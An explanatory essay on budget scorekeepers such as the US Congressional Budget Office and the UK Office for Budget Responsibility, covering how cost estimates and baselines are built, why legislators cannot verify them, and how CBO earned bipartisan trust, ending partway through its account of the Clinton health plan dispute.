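# Budget scorekeepers and fiscal councils: how legislatures came to trust forecasts they cannot check, and what that means for AI policy scoring

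## What budget scorekeepers do and why legislators cannot check them

A budget scorekeeper is a public office that estimates how a proposed law would change government spending, revenue and borrowing. The two best known are the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the United States and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in the United Kingdom. Both also forecast the public finances as a whole. Legislators from rival parties have these offices' figures when they vote, but very few could reproduce one.

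In the first days of July 2025, members of the US House of Representatives had to decide whether to accept the Senate's changes to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut taxes, changed Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and put more money into defence and immigration enforcement. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had expected the version the House first passed to add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, excluding interest, according to a summary by the American Action Forum, a think tank. The Senate passed its version on 1 July, and the bill became law on 4 July, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025), dated 21 July, gives a figure of $3.4 trillion for the enacted text.

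CBO had sent Congress estimates of the bill before the votes. To check whether the extra $1 trillion was right, she would have needed to know how many people would drop off Medicaid under the new rules, how much of their own money states would spend to replace lost federal funds, and how many firms would bring investment forward to claim a tax break. Then she would have had to convert all of it into dollars for each of ten years. No congressional office can do that in three days, so she could only trust the number or ignore it.

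### Forecasts, baselines and cost estimates

An office of this kind is formally called an independent fiscal institution, or fiscal council. It is a publicly funded, non-partisan body that analyses public finances and is independent of the government of the day. *Principles for independent fiscal institutions and case studies* (von Trapp, Lienert and Wehner, 2016) is the broadest set of case studies from the years when most of these bodies were new. It covers 18 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. A third of the institutions studied were parliamentary budget offices like CBO, which work for the legislature and are more likely than the others to estimate the cost of policies. Over half were stand-alone bodies or came under the executive's authority. The OBR is in this second group, though it answers to Parliament as well as to the government.

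To put a cost on a bill, a scorekeeper needs something to measure it against. That is the baseline, a projection of spending and revenue without the bill. CBO builds its spending projections on the assumption that current laws will generally stay in place. A cost estimate, which people in Washington call a score, is then a subtraction:

cost of the bill in a given year = deficit with the bill − deficit in the baseline

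The headline figure is the sum of the yearly estimates, usually over a decade. The British call the estimated effect of a single measure a policy costing. The figure depends as much on the baseline as on the bill. Much of the 2025 law extended income tax cuts that were due to lapse. The baseline included their expiry, so extending them counted as a cost.

A forecast projects what the government will raise, spend and borrow in total, rather than what any one policy will cost. It takes into account the laws already passed, wages, prices, interest rates and the number of pensioners. The central forecast in the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* runs five years ahead. The October 2026 edition had the British economy growing by 1.2% that year and 1% the next, according to LBC's *UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year*, and the Chancellor's headroom, the margin by which he expects to meet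 his own borrowing rule, falling to £15 billion in 2029-30 from an earlier £26 billion.

CBO's February 2026 budget outlook contains a forecast of the total deficit and estimates of how particular policies affect it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *GOP tax law fuels steeper deficits partly buffered by Trump’s tariff revenue*, CBO expected the 2025 tax law to add $4.7 trillion to deficits over the next ten years, new tariffs to subtract $3 trillion, and lower immigration to add $0.5 trillion. The forecast of the total can be right even when the estimates within it are wrong. If CBO had overstated both the cost of the tax law and the yield of the tariffs by $1 trillion, the errors would have cancelled, leaving the projected total unchanged.

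The $4.7 trillion and $3.4 trillion figures describe the same law. The larger one includes interest, covers a slightly later decade, and uses dynamic analysis, which counts the law's effects on the whole economy and how those effects change the budget. A legislator who hears both figures in one debate could easily conclude that somebody is lying.

### The offices that produce the numbers

CBO came out of a fight over who controlled budget information. The president had had his own budget bureau since 1921, but Congress, by CBO's account of its origins, could not produce budgetary and economic information independently of the executive. In the summer of 1974, members objected to President Nixon's threats to withhold money that Congress had voted for programmes he disliked. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act became law that July. It created a budget committee in each chamber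 and established CBO to give them and the rest of Congress impartial figures. The office opened on 24 February 1975, when Alice Rivlin became its first director.

The Congressional Budget Office is still small. In *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*, its director, Phillip Swagel (2026), reported that it had 274 positions on 13 March 2026. He expected the office to shrink to about 268 that year to pay for cybersecurity, and he asked Congress for $76.3 million for 2027, 85% of it for pay and benefits, to reach 285. In 2025 the office produced 975 cost estimates, 779 for bills that set up or change programmes and 196 for bills that appropriate money. It also answered thousands of requests for technical help with drafts and published 112 reports, papers and similar products. In *Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal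 Year 2026*, Swagel told a House subcommittee that the office had produced about 1,100 cost estimates in 2024 and still could not do everything that members asked for.

A separate team, the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), estimates how tax legislation would change revenue. The committee dates from 1926 and draws its members from the tax-writing committees of the two chambers. By law, its staff's revenue estimates are the official ones for all tax legislation that Congress considers, and CBO incorporates them into its own cost estimates. JCT is responsible for the revenue provisions in the $3.4 trillion estimate, so a member who doubts the figure for the tax cuts would need to question different people from a member who doubts the figure for Medicaid.

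The UK set up the OBR in 2010 and gave it a statute, the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act, in 2011. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) describes its legal duty as examining and reporting on the sustainability of the public finances. The OBR publishes two forecasts a year, which the government intends to adopt as the official ones for the annual Budget, and yearly reports on the accuracy of past forecasts and on long-term risks. A three-member Budget Responsibility Committee, which Jonathan Haskel now chairs, is responsible for the judgements. The OBR also scrutinises and certifies the government's estimates of what its measures will cost, but it may not examine alternative policies, so an opposition party cannot have it assess a rival plan.

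That division of labour probably explains much of the difference in size between the OBR and CBO, because checking a department's costing takes fewer people than producing one from scratch. In the mid-2010s, von Trapp and colleagues put the OBR among the institutions with fewer than 30 staff, while CBO had 246.

### Four obstacles to an audit

In November 2025 members of the House Budget Committee pressed Swagel on the benefits of an independent audit of CBO, according to the committee's *Top Moments* (2025). Strictly speaking, auditing an estimate means re-deriving it from its data, assumptions and model. Reading the explanation is easier, and CBO publishes a good deal to help readers. In its yearly transparency report, CBO (2026) listed 51 data files released in 2025, computer code for some of its models, and written answers to 37 questions members sent after hearings. The director also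 met more than a hundred members in person or in groups. All of this helps members understand the estimates, but re-deriving one would take much more.

CBO finishes its estimate before the floor vote in almost all cases, Swagel told Congress, but that leaves members little time to test it. CBO produces 975 estimates a year, or nearly three a day. In Britain, the OBR needs at least ten weeks' notice to make a forecast, and MPs see the result on Budget day. The Chancellor requested the forecast of 28 October 2026 on 31 July, nearly thirteen weeks ahead, as OBR (2026) announced. Extra staff would save some time. Swagel argued in 2025 that a bigger budget would let CBO produce estimates faster when demand surges. But nobody can finish an estimate of the final text before that text exists, and party leaders, whose reasons for hurrying are unrelated to CBO's staffing, decide how long members then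 have to examine it.

Even with three months before a vote, most legislators would lack the skill to check a cost estimate. Costing takes people who know the particular programme, as von Trapp and colleagues point out, and even CBO brings in consultants on health care, farming and nutrition programmes, and economic forecasting. CBO (2026) wrote a technical paper of more than thirty pages to explain how it had modelled the economic effects of the 2025 law, with separate parts on how state governments would adjust their own budgets and on how a changed economy would affect the federal budget. The paper came out on 20 February 2026, seven months after the law. An economist can follow it, but most legislators are not economists and have other work to do.

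Hiring removes this obstacle more easily than the others, though not if each member hires separately. Congress has 535 voting members. Dividing CBO's 274 positions among them would give each member about half an analyst, who would have to cover subjects as different as student loans and submarines. That is a decent argument for having one pooled office.

Some of CBO's inputs are confidential. It uses federal tax information and had more than twenty data-sharing agreements with other agencies in 2025, and it must protect much of what it receives under the same confidentiality rules as the agency that supplied it. Even when CBO publishes a model's code, it may have to withhold the records the code runs on. More staff would not help, since new employees would need the same legal permission to see the data. The restrictions can also block CBO, which lost access to income data on student borrowers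 when the Department of Education began taking those data directly from the tax authorities. CBO is asking Congress to restore that access.

Even a legislator with a year to spare, a doctorate in economics and every tax record in the country could not check a score. A score estimates the difference between two futures, one with the law and one without it, and only one of them happens. Legislators can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, but they can never observe the difference that a score estimates.

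One example is the dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which redesigned the prescription drug benefit in Medicare, the American health programme for older people. In July 2026 three Republican committee chairs claimed that CBO had first expected the change to save $129 billion and that it had instead raised costs by $700 billion. Their press release, EIN Presswire's *CBO Confirms Democrats’ Inflation Expansion Act Raised Costs for Seniors & Taxpayers*, is partisan, and the attribution of the increase to the law is the chairs' own. Even if the figures are accurate, much of the $700 billion is a projection, and spending records do not show how much of the money already spent was due to the law. Dividing the increase between the law and everything else that affects drug spending requires an estimate of what spending would have been without the law. The chairs relied for that estimate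 on a new letter from CBO, whose first estimate they were attacking.

In April 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, complained to MPs that the OBR had scored nothing for a behavioural response to his government's welfare reforms, meaning a change in what people do because the policy changes. City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* quotes his words, "not a single person changes their behaviour". He may have had a point, but his own backbenchers then rebelled and the government reversed most of the reforms, so no later evidence can show who was right.

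Researchers can reduce the uncertainty after a law takes effect, for example by comparing people it affected with similar people it did not. But this produces another estimate, usually years after the vote, and hiring more staff would not change that. Swagel promises to look back at the accuracy of cost estimates "when the necessary data are available", which is about as much as anyone could promise.

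Even where hiring works, it has a limit. If Congress employed a hundred auditors to re-derive CBO's scores, it would have a second scorekeeper that its members could check no better than they can check CBO now. Members who cannot do the calculations themselves eventually have to rely on someone who can. The OBR is fairly open about this reliance. It accepts that people may disagree with its conclusions, and asks them to be confident that its forecasts rest on professional judgement and "not on political considerations or wishful thinking".

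A legislator who cannot check an estimate needs some other reason to trust it. Legislatures have dealt with this problem for about fifty years with estimates made by economists in public offices. They may soon face it again with AI policy scoring, the use of AI systems to produce all or part of an estimate of a policy's effects. CBO's budget request for 2027 already lists artificial intelligence platforms among the things it would buy.

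## How a cost estimate is made

CBO must produce a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves, and it produces others when committees or party leaders ask. It had 282 estimates in preparation at the end of March 2026, according to CBO (2026). For each one, analysts read the text, establish the baseline and predict how agencies will carry out the law. They then count the people it affects, allow for changes in behaviour and work out the cost in each year. They add any revenue figures from JCT, and colleagues review the estimate before CBO publishes it.

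Part of a cost estimate is computation, which anyone with the same inputs could repeat with the same result. Part is convention, the rules that Congress or CBO set in advance so that every bill is treated the same way. The rest is judgement, on which competent analysts could differ. A member of Congress who distrusts a score can recheck a computation and ask Congress to change a convention, but can only argue with a judgement.

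Section 71301 of the 2025 tax and health law involved all three. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, people without affordable cover from an employer or a public programme can buy insurance on public marketplaces, and many get a federal subsidy called the premium tax credit. From 2027, section 71301 ends that credit for many immigrants who are in the country legally, including refugees, people with asylum and temporary workers. CBO expected this to cut direct spending, which continues under existing law without a yearly vote, by $69.8 billion over ten years. Representative Andrew Clyde later asked how many people the section would affect, and CBO's reply in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) explains the method.

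### Reading the text and predicting the agencies

An analyst first has to decide what a bill means. Section 71301 was fairly easy to interpret because it listed the groups that would keep the credit, such as permanent residents. In a February paper on uncertainty, CBO (2025) described a harder case, a 2019 bill on medical care for Native Americans in jail. The Indian Health Service thought the bill could oblige it to provide much more care. CBO's analysts thought it only clarified who was responsible for some inmates, and they estimated that it would cost almost nothing. The agency's reading would have led to a higher estimate, and no model could have settled which reading was right.

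Even a clear text leaves decisions to the officials who will carry it out. Another section of the 2025 law requires people to verify their eligibility before they receive the credit, but does not specify whether they must pay the full premium while they wait. In CBO's *Clarifications of Marketplace Coverage and Eligibility Under Public Law 119-21* (2025), Swagel told three committee chairs that they were unlikely to have to, because people waiting for a similar check do not have to pay it now. For the 2022 law on Medicare drug prices, CBO had to anticipate how the health department would choose the drugs. CBO can ask an agency about its plans, but the agency may not follow them. The Internal Revenue Service told CBO in 2021 how it would spend new money for tax enforcement, and then spent it differently.

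### The baseline rules

CBO has much less freedom over the baseline. Section 257 of the Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires it to assume that current laws stay in place, with exceptions reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985*. CBO must assume that spending programmes continue after the law behind them expires if they date from before August 1997 and cost more than $50 million in the current year. For newer programmes, the assumption depends on how the Budget Committees or the White House budget office scored them. CBO must also assume that Social Security and other entitlements pay out in full, even after the trust fund behind them runs out of money, and that excise taxes that feed a trust fund continue at current rates.

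In the January 2025 baseline, these exceptions added $3.1 trillion to the deficits that CBO projected for 2026–2035, before interest:

$1.8 trillion (continuing programmes) + $1.7 trillion (entitlements in full) − $0.4 trillion (excise taxes) = $3.1 trillion

Food assistance for poor households (SNAP) accounts for $1.1 trillion of the continuing programmes, and Social Security's retirement fund for $1.4 trillion of the entitlements. CBO expects that fund to run out in 2033, after which it could legally pay only what it collects, roughly a quarter less than the benefits people are due.

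The exceptions affect scores because they determine what counts as a change. A bill that renews food assistance on its existing terms costs nothing against the baseline, while a bill that renews an expiring income tax cut is scored at the tax cut's full cost. Congress created this difference by writing one rule for old spending programmes and another for income taxes, and it has no economic rationale. A bill to keep paying full Social Security benefits after 2033 would also show no extra benefit spending, although the trust fund would not have the money to pay them. When a bill extends an expiring programme that the baseline assumes will continue, CBO typically gives the cost against current law too. Congress can also choose a different baseline, as Senate Republicans did for the tax cuts in 2025.

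For money that Congress votes one year at a time, CBO takes the latest amount and raises it with inflation. The $3.1 trillion does not include the effect of this rule. Without some such rule, projected deficits would be tens of trillions of dollars smaller and a poor guide to future borrowing. But the rule can also carry forward money that Congress meant to spend only once. CBO asked the Budget Committees whether to carry forward the funding in the 2021 infrastructure law, then followed the statutory rule and did so, which added $839 billion of spending to the 2022–2032 projections.

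Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline* concludes that CBO has little independence in assembling the baseline, apart from making its own economic forecast. That is mostly right, but CBO also uses judgement when it projects spending on individual programmes. For example, the agriculture department must review the cost of a healthy diet every five years, and the maximum food benefit depends on the result. CBO expects the 2027 and 2032 reviews to raise that cost, so its baseline includes the increases. In 2024 it scored a farm bill that would have limited future increases to inflation. The saving from such a limit depends on how much the reviews would otherwise have raised benefits, which nobody yet knows.

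### Counting half of a proposed rule

Government departments also change policy by regulation, and CBO has a convention for including pending rules in its baseline. If the administration has formally proposed a rule, CBO typically includes 50 percent of its estimated effect. Once the rule is final, CBO includes the full effect. If officials have only talked about a change, CBO includes none.

The score of an unchanged bill can therefore depend on when CBO scores it. Suppose a bill would write into law a policy that saves $10 billion. Before a department proposes the same policy as a rule, CBO credits the bill with the full $10 billion. After the proposal, CBO credits it with $5 billion, because the baseline already includes the other half. Once the rule is final, the baseline includes all the savings, and CBO credits the bill with nothing. For the parts of the House's 2025 bill that overlapped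 with a proposed rule on the insurance marketplaces, CBO (2025) counted only the half of the budgetary effect that was not already in the baseline.

The health department proposed that rule in March 2025 and made it final in June, before the bill became law in July. CBO's estimate of the enacted law still counted half of the proposed rule's effects, because CBO had agreed with the Budget Committees to consider only court decisions and executive actions up to 10 April. A fixed date lets members compare drafts of a bill against the same baseline, but it also meant that CBO was still treating the rule as uncertain at the final votes, after it had been made final.

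CBO uses the 50 percent figure because it is uncertain whether the rule will take effect and what it will do. The figure is likely to be wrong for any single rule, since the department usually either adopts the policy or drops it. It is accurate only as an average over many rules, and only if roughly half of the expected effects occur.

### Pricing section 71301

To count the immigrants who would lose the credit, CBO started with data from the immigration service and the State Department on how many people held each immigration status. It adjusted those figures to match its own population projections and to account for policy changes up to 10 April. Then it narrowed the group to people who would meet the credit's other conditions, including income limits. These steps are largely computation, though they rely on a population forecast.

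CBO then estimated how many of these people would have bought insurance on the marketplaces if the law had stayed the same. It assumed that recent immigrants use federal benefits less than similar people born in the United States, citing three outside studies. A large part of the $69.8 billion depends on this judgement about behaviour. If immigrants sign up more often than CBO assumed, the section takes the credit from more people and saves more money.

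The evidence for behavioural assumptions varies a great deal. For a 2020 bill that gave members of the armed forces longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, CBO had only limited information from federal agencies and estimated that 75% would pay. It had much better evidence on people who overstate their income to qualify for the premium tax credit. In states that had not expanded Medicaid, most people had to report an income above the poverty line to get the credit. CBO found 1.7 million people in 2023 who reported incomes between 100% and 105% of that line, 2.6 times as many as in the next band up. From these figures and other data, it estimated that 1.3 million enrollees had deliberately overstated their income that year. Honest reporting would be unlikely to produce so many incomes just above the threshold, although CBO could not know what any of these people intended.

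CBO estimated that section 71301 would reduce subsidised marketplace coverage by an average of 800,000 person-years annually from 2025 to 2034. A person-year is one person covered for twelve months, or two people for six months each. CBO expected the Basic Health Program, through which states insure people with incomes a little too high for Medicaid, to lose another 200,000 person-years annually. It did not estimate how many different people would be affected.

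With those figures a member can make a simple check:

$69.8 billion ÷ (1 million person-years × 10 years) ≈ $7,000 per person-year

That is a believable subsidy for a year of American health insurance. An answer of $700 or $70,000 would have suggested a misplaced decimal point. The figure is rough because CBO gives the two averages in round hundreds of thousands. If each could be off by 50,000, the true answer is between $6,300 and $7,800.

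The $69.8 billion also leaves out the effect on revenue. If the credit is larger than the income tax someone owes, the excess counts as spending and the rest as lost revenue, so a change to the credit usually affects both. Georgetown CCF's *Medicaid, CHIP and Affordable Care Act Marketplace Cuts and Other Health Provisions* (2025) warns that CBO's spending figures for single provisions of the law omit revenue effects. CBO's summary of the enacted law doesn't show the revenue effect of section 71301 separately. It gives revenue only for whole titles, and the Finance title, which contains that section, also contains the tax cuts.

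A different bill gives some idea of how much could be missing. In CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of S. 3385, the Lower Health Care Costs Act* (2025), a change to the same credit would raise spending by $64.8 billion over ten years and lower revenue by about $18 billion. If section 71301 raised revenue in the same proportion to its spending cut, its total saving would be about $89 billion, or $9,000 per person-year. The proportion is probably smaller, because many of the people who lose the credit are unlikely to owe much income tax, but the order of magnitude is the same either way.

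CBO's estimate implies savings of about $5,400 per person-year lost in the first five years of the decade and $8,000 in the next five. For the first five years, CBO expected the section to save $21.8 billion, with an average loss of 800,000 person-years a year across both programmes. Rising premiums would explain part of the increase and rounding another part, but a member could reasonably ask CBO about the rest.

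Dividing the saving by the number of person-years does not test the enrolment forecast, because both figures depend on it. If CBO had expected half as many immigrants to enrol, it would have expected about half the saving, and the answer would still be $7,000. A member can use this calculation to check the price of a year's coverage, but not the number of people expected to enrol, which relied most on CBO's judgement.

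Estimates for separate provisions also can't always be added together to get their combined effect. CBO estimated that section 71301 alone would leave 900,000 more people uninsured in 2034. Its separate estimates for the law's marketplace provisions sum to 2.4 million, but its estimate for all of them together is 2.1 million, because some people would lose coverage under more than one provision.

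### Review and publication

Before an estimate goes out, reviewers check that the results are consistent and that any differences have a logical explanation, and then people at several levels of CBO review it again (CBO 2018). While preparing an estimate, analysts also consult outsiders, including professors, industry groups, state officials and two standing panels of advisers, one on economics and one on health. These checks can catch a slip or an unusual assumption, but they are less likely to catch an error that most specialists share.

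Many published estimates have a section called "Basis of Estimate", which describes the data, the reasoning and the main uncertainties. The headline figure usually leaves out interest on the extra borrowing, a long-standing convention that the Budget Committees could change. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, put the cost of the fiscal year 2026 reconciliation bill at $94 billion with interest, compared with CBO's headline figure of $72 billion (*CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion*).

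### One figure for a range of outcomes

A CBO estimate gives a single amount for each year, although the analysts know that the outcome could fall anywhere in a range. CBO says they aim for the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes. They probably give a single number mainly because Congress uses the estimates to enforce budget rules as well as to inform debate. If a committee could spend $10 billion and CBO estimated that its bill would cost between $8 billion and $13 billion, somebody would still have to decide whether the bill broke the limit, and that person would have considerable power over the bill.

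The middle of a range may be an outcome that nobody expects. In 2012 the Supreme Court in effect let each state choose whether to expand Medicaid. CBO estimated what share of the affected people lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, and weighed the probabilities, rather than predicting each state's choice. A 2023 rail safety bill would have paid communities for cleaning up chemical spills. CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or $18.4 million a year. It also expected most spills to cost less than the average and the worst ones several times more, so costs well above $18.4 million in a single year would not show that the estimate was poor.

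CBO sometimes has to make an estimate without basic data. A 2019 bill would have charged a royalty on gold, copper and other minerals from federal land, but the government does not collect full records of how much miners take out. CBO pieced together an estimate from a report on gold in Nevada, national production figures and maps of mines. It had a firmer count of potential beneficiaries for another 2019 bill, on benefits for sailors who had served off Vietnam, because the Defense Department knew how many had been there. CBO still had to estimate how many were alive, how many had a qualifying illness and how many already received payments.

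When only a single figure is given, an estimate built from payroll records looks as firm as one built from maps of mines, unless the reader turns to the explanation. Since December 2014 the OBR has rated each policy costing for the uncertainty in its data, its modelling and the behaviour it assumes. In 2018 a member of Congress asked CBO whether it had considered doing the same. Publishing such grades seems better than publishing the figure alone, because the budget rules could still use the single figure and members would know which scores are weak. CBO does sometimes offer a range. In January 2026 it promised one for a bill on how Medicare pays for drugs given by doctors, an area where it has no experience of negotiated prices to draw on.

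### Dynamic analysis

A conventional score accounts for how people, firms and state governments react to a law, but not for any change in the size of the economy. For a tax cut, it would include the extra revenue from people declaring more of their income, but not the effects of people working longer hours and raising total output. A dynamic estimate includes both. CRFB's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office* says CBO provides dynamic estimates "when possible", which in practice tends to mean for major bills when there is time. CBO published a dynamic estimate of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 17 June 2025, weeks after the House passed its version.

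CBO first estimates how the law would change output, employment, interest rates and other features of the economy. It then uses what its *Explaining Analytical Methods* calls the budgetary feedback model to estimate how those changes would affect revenue and spending. Most of the argument is about the first step, where economists disagree about how much more people work when their taxes fall, how much more firms invest, and how far government borrowing pushes up interest rates and displaces private investment.

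Small disagreements about a law's economic effects can change whether it is estimated to pay for part of itself. Suppose an economy and its government's debt are each $30 trillion, close to the American figures, and the government collects 17 cents in tax from each extra dollar of output. A law that raises output by 0.5% brings in about $25 billion a year. If the borrowing behind it also raises the interest rate on the debt by a tenth of a percentage point, the government eventually pays $30 billion a year more in interest, which is more than the added revenue. An economist who expects a stronger response from workers, or a weaker one from interest rates, will find that the same law covers part of its own cost.

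When a law adds to the debt year after year, modellers also have to assume how the government will eventually deal with that debt, because people who expect higher taxes may behave differently from people who expect spending cuts. Data can't show in advance which assumption is right, since that depends on what future Congresses do.

Supporters of a tax cut tend to prefer assumptions with strong growth, and opponents tend to stress the debt, so a dynamic score gives each side more to dispute than a conventional one. But the conventional score is not neutral, because leaving out a law's effects on the wider economy amounts to assuming that they don't change the budget. That is unlikely to be right for a law as large as the one passed in 2025. The two scores of the House bill are also hard to compare, because CBO's dynamic estimate included interest on the new debt and its conventional estimate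 did not.

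## How the Congressional Budget Office won the confidence of both parties

Members of Congress cannot check the judgements behind CBO's estimates, so they had to decide whether to trust the people who made them. In 1975 they had little evidence on which to decide. Alice Rivlin, CBO's first director, recalled in a speech forty years later (Brookings, *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*) that the Budget Act of 1974 covered CBO only briefly and left its size and organisation open. The new Budget Committees had already hired analysts, some of whom thought they could do CBO's job themselves. Reporters doubted that a non-partisan office could survive in Congress.

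Alice Rivlin, an economist, partly owed her appointment as the CBO's first director to a scandal. The House and Senate had each picked a different candidate, and neither gave way for months. Then an incident with a stripper ended the career of Wilbur Mills, a powerful House committee chairman, and the two chambers agreed on Rivlin, the Senate's choice.

Philip Joyce, a former CBO analyst who teaches public policy at the University of Maryland, wrote the first book-length history of the office, *The Congressional Budget Office*, drawing on interviews with people who took part in the budget debates. At a 2015 Brookings event, *The Congressional Budget Office at 40*, he attributed CBO's credibility to its leaders and staff, a few disputes with presidents, and the Budget Committees' protection.

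### Rivlin's founding choices

Rivlin decided early that CBO would never recommend a policy. In *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office* (2018), she called this her most important contribution to the office's non-partisan credibility. If Congress asked, CBO would set out options with their costs and likely effects. If it had endorsed a bill and then estimated its cost, opponents could reasonably have suspected the analysts of keeping the estimate low to help the bill pass. The White House budget office always faces that suspicion. Susan Tanaka, who had worked at both offices, said at the Brookings event that part of the White House office's job was to advocate for the president's policies, whoever the president was.

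The rule cannot stop politicians from using a CBO figure to attack a proposal. June O'Neill, director from 1995 to 1999, recalled that CBO had once estimated low, middle and high options for missile defence without a specific bill. Opponents seized on the high figure, and the Republican leader Bob Dole complained that CBO had killed the programme, according to Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers*.

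The rule also limits what CBO can usefully tell Congress. Joyce (2021), in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, accepted that members ought to weigh benefits as well as costs. A health programme that lengthens lives can look bad in a cost estimate, because people who live longer draw more government-funded care. But he argued that if CBO put a dollar value on benefits, it would come very close to making recommendations. Congress gets a more credible cost estimate as a result, but has to look elsewhere for information about most of the benefits.

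Rivlin hired staff for technical skill, without regard to party. Hiring this way prevents a new majority from treating CBO posts as rewards and lets analysts give unwelcome answers without expecting to lose their jobs at the next election. The practice worked only because later directors kept the staff. When Rudolph Penner succeeded Rivlin in 1983, some people advised him to dismiss everyone, as a newly elected member of Congress might. He refused because he wanted to preserve the office's non-partisan image. Long-serving staff probably also restrain directors, since a director who wanted to change a figure for political reasons would have to overrule analysts who knew why the change was wrong.

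The Act gave the two chambers one shared office, and Rivlin made it serve both parties as well. In a memo of January 1976, reproduced in the Congressional Budget Office's *Alice M. Rivlin, CBO's Founding Director*, she told senior staff that their work had to be free of "any partisan tinge" and help the whole Congress. A committee that dislikes an estimate cannot turn to another official scorekeeper. One chairman told Dan Crippen, director from 1999 to 2003, that when he ate out he could choose a different restaurant. Crippen replied that the chairman was part owner of this one. A committee's senior minority member can also request an analysis.

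CBO also made its work available to anyone who asked, so a committee chairman could not easily quote the helpful parts of a study and hide the rest. Rivlin wanted non-economists to be able to read the reports, and in May 1975 she told her staff to avoid jargon and explain concepts as they went along. She held press conferences and appeared on network television, which was unusual for congressional staff. Members criticised her for being too public, according to Joyce, and she later kept a lower profile.

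Cahill writes in *The Congressional Budget Office*, a review of Joyce's book, that Rivlin also put cost estimates and policy studies in separate divisions because she feared that the steady demand for estimates would crowd out the studies. Although it usually found a sponsor on the Budget Committees first, CBO could start a study without waiting for a request, which let it prepare for a debate before the parties had settled their positions.

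### Appointing and removing the director

Under the Budget Act, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (usually the majority party's longest-serving senator) appoint the director after hearing from the two Budget Committees. The Act requires them to ignore party and consider only fitness for the job. Directors serve four-year terms and can be reappointed. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, without giving a reason.

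These rules protect CBO from the president, who can neither choose nor dismiss the director, but much less from Congress. The director's term expires in the January after a midterm election, on the day the new Congress begins, so a party that has just won both chambers can choose the next director at once, without votes from the other party.

Each chamber can also block the other's choice, even when the same party controls both. Penner left in April 1987 (Econbrowser, *The 50th anniversary of Alice Rivlin's tenure as the founding director*, 2025), and the post stayed vacant until 1989 because the House and Senate, both controlled by Democrats, could not agree on a successor. The budget analyst Stanley Collender told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that CBO's credibility had never been low, "just its influence". The deputy takes over during a vacancy, so the estimates continue. Five deputies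 have served as acting director for about three years in total, more than half of it during this vacancy (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Budget Office*).

Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, his administration wanted to get rid of Rivlin. Reagan could not dismiss her, but the Republican-controlled Senate could have removed her by resolution. Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, kept her in the job, saying that she was doing it well and that Congress did not treat CBO that way. She stayed until August 1983, several months after her term had expired.

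### Carter's energy plan

Rivlin was associated with the Democrats, and in 1975 she accused Gerald Ford's Republican administration of overstating spending to justify cuts. Two years later, when Democrats controlled both chambers, she had to assess the main domestic proposal of a Democratic president, Jimmy Carter's energy plan. Carter claimed it would reduce oil imports by 4.5 million barrels a day by 1985. CBO estimated a reduction of 3.6 million, 20% less.

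CBO had accepted part of Carter's figure without examining it. The summary of Congressional Budget Office's *President Carter's energy proposals* records that the office had not analysed proposals such as new building standards. The administration expected those to save 1.3 million barrels a day, and the Congressional Budget Office assumed that they would. For the rest of the plan, the disagreement was larger:

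administration: 4.5 − 1.3 = 3.2 million barrels a day

CBO: 3.6 − 1.3 = 2.3 million barrels a day, or 28% less

CBO disputed the savings from converting power stations to coal and from lower fuel use by lorries. It also expected most of the savings from home insulation to happen even without the proposed tax credit.

At a press briefing, Rivlin said that Carter had talked a great deal about sacrifice but that she could not see it in the plan. Her office, the Congressional Budget Office, was milder in its testimony, calling the strategies generally effective and the estimated savings "slightly optimistic". The office had embarrassed a Democratic president, but the Democratic Congress spent a good deal of time on the analysis and eventually approved the plan.

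### Reagan's budgets

Reagan had promised to balance the budget by 1984. In its 1981 outlook, the Congressional Budget Office expected deficits of about $65 billion in 1982 and about $50 billion in 1984. The dispute grew the following year, when the Republican-controlled Senate Appropriations Committee asked for an analysis of the president's next budget. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that deficits would exceed the administration's figures by $12.5 billion in 1982 and $54.3 billion in 1985. Interest on the extra borrowing would add $14.5 billion in 1985, bringing that year's gap to almost $69 billion.

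Critics called the administration's optimistic economic forecast the "rosy scenario", and Penner recalled that it made CBO the place to go for budget figures. Penner, a Republican, was no less critical of Reagan's figures than Rivlin had been. In February 1985 the administration said that its new budget would cut spending by $51 billion in the next fiscal year and $507 billion over five years. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Penner put the cuts at $33 billion and $364 billion, though he still called the budget a major assault on the deficit. William Gray, the Democratic chairman of the House Budget Committee, could now cite a Republican's lower estimates against the administration, and he called the budget an "old-fashioned shell game".

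### Clinton's health plan

The sharpest of these disputes came under Robert Reischauer, who had been Rivlin's deputy and became director in 1989, when Democrats controlled both chambers. In 1993 President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, proposed health insurance for all Americans. Most employers would pay at least 80% of their workers' premiums, and new bodies called health alliances would collect the money and buy the insurance. The administration expected the plan to reduce deficits by $58 billion from 1995 to 2000. CBO reported in February 1994 that the plan would increase them by $74 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Office Sees Health Plan Widening Deficit*.

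Over a third of that difference was in 2000. The Congressional Research Service (1994) reported that the administration projected a $38 billion reduction for that year, while CBO projected a $10 billion increase. CBO expected subsidies for employers to cost $25 billion more that year than the administration did, which would account for about half of the $48 billion gap. CBO expected higher premiums and a more generous package of benefits than the average American plan offered.

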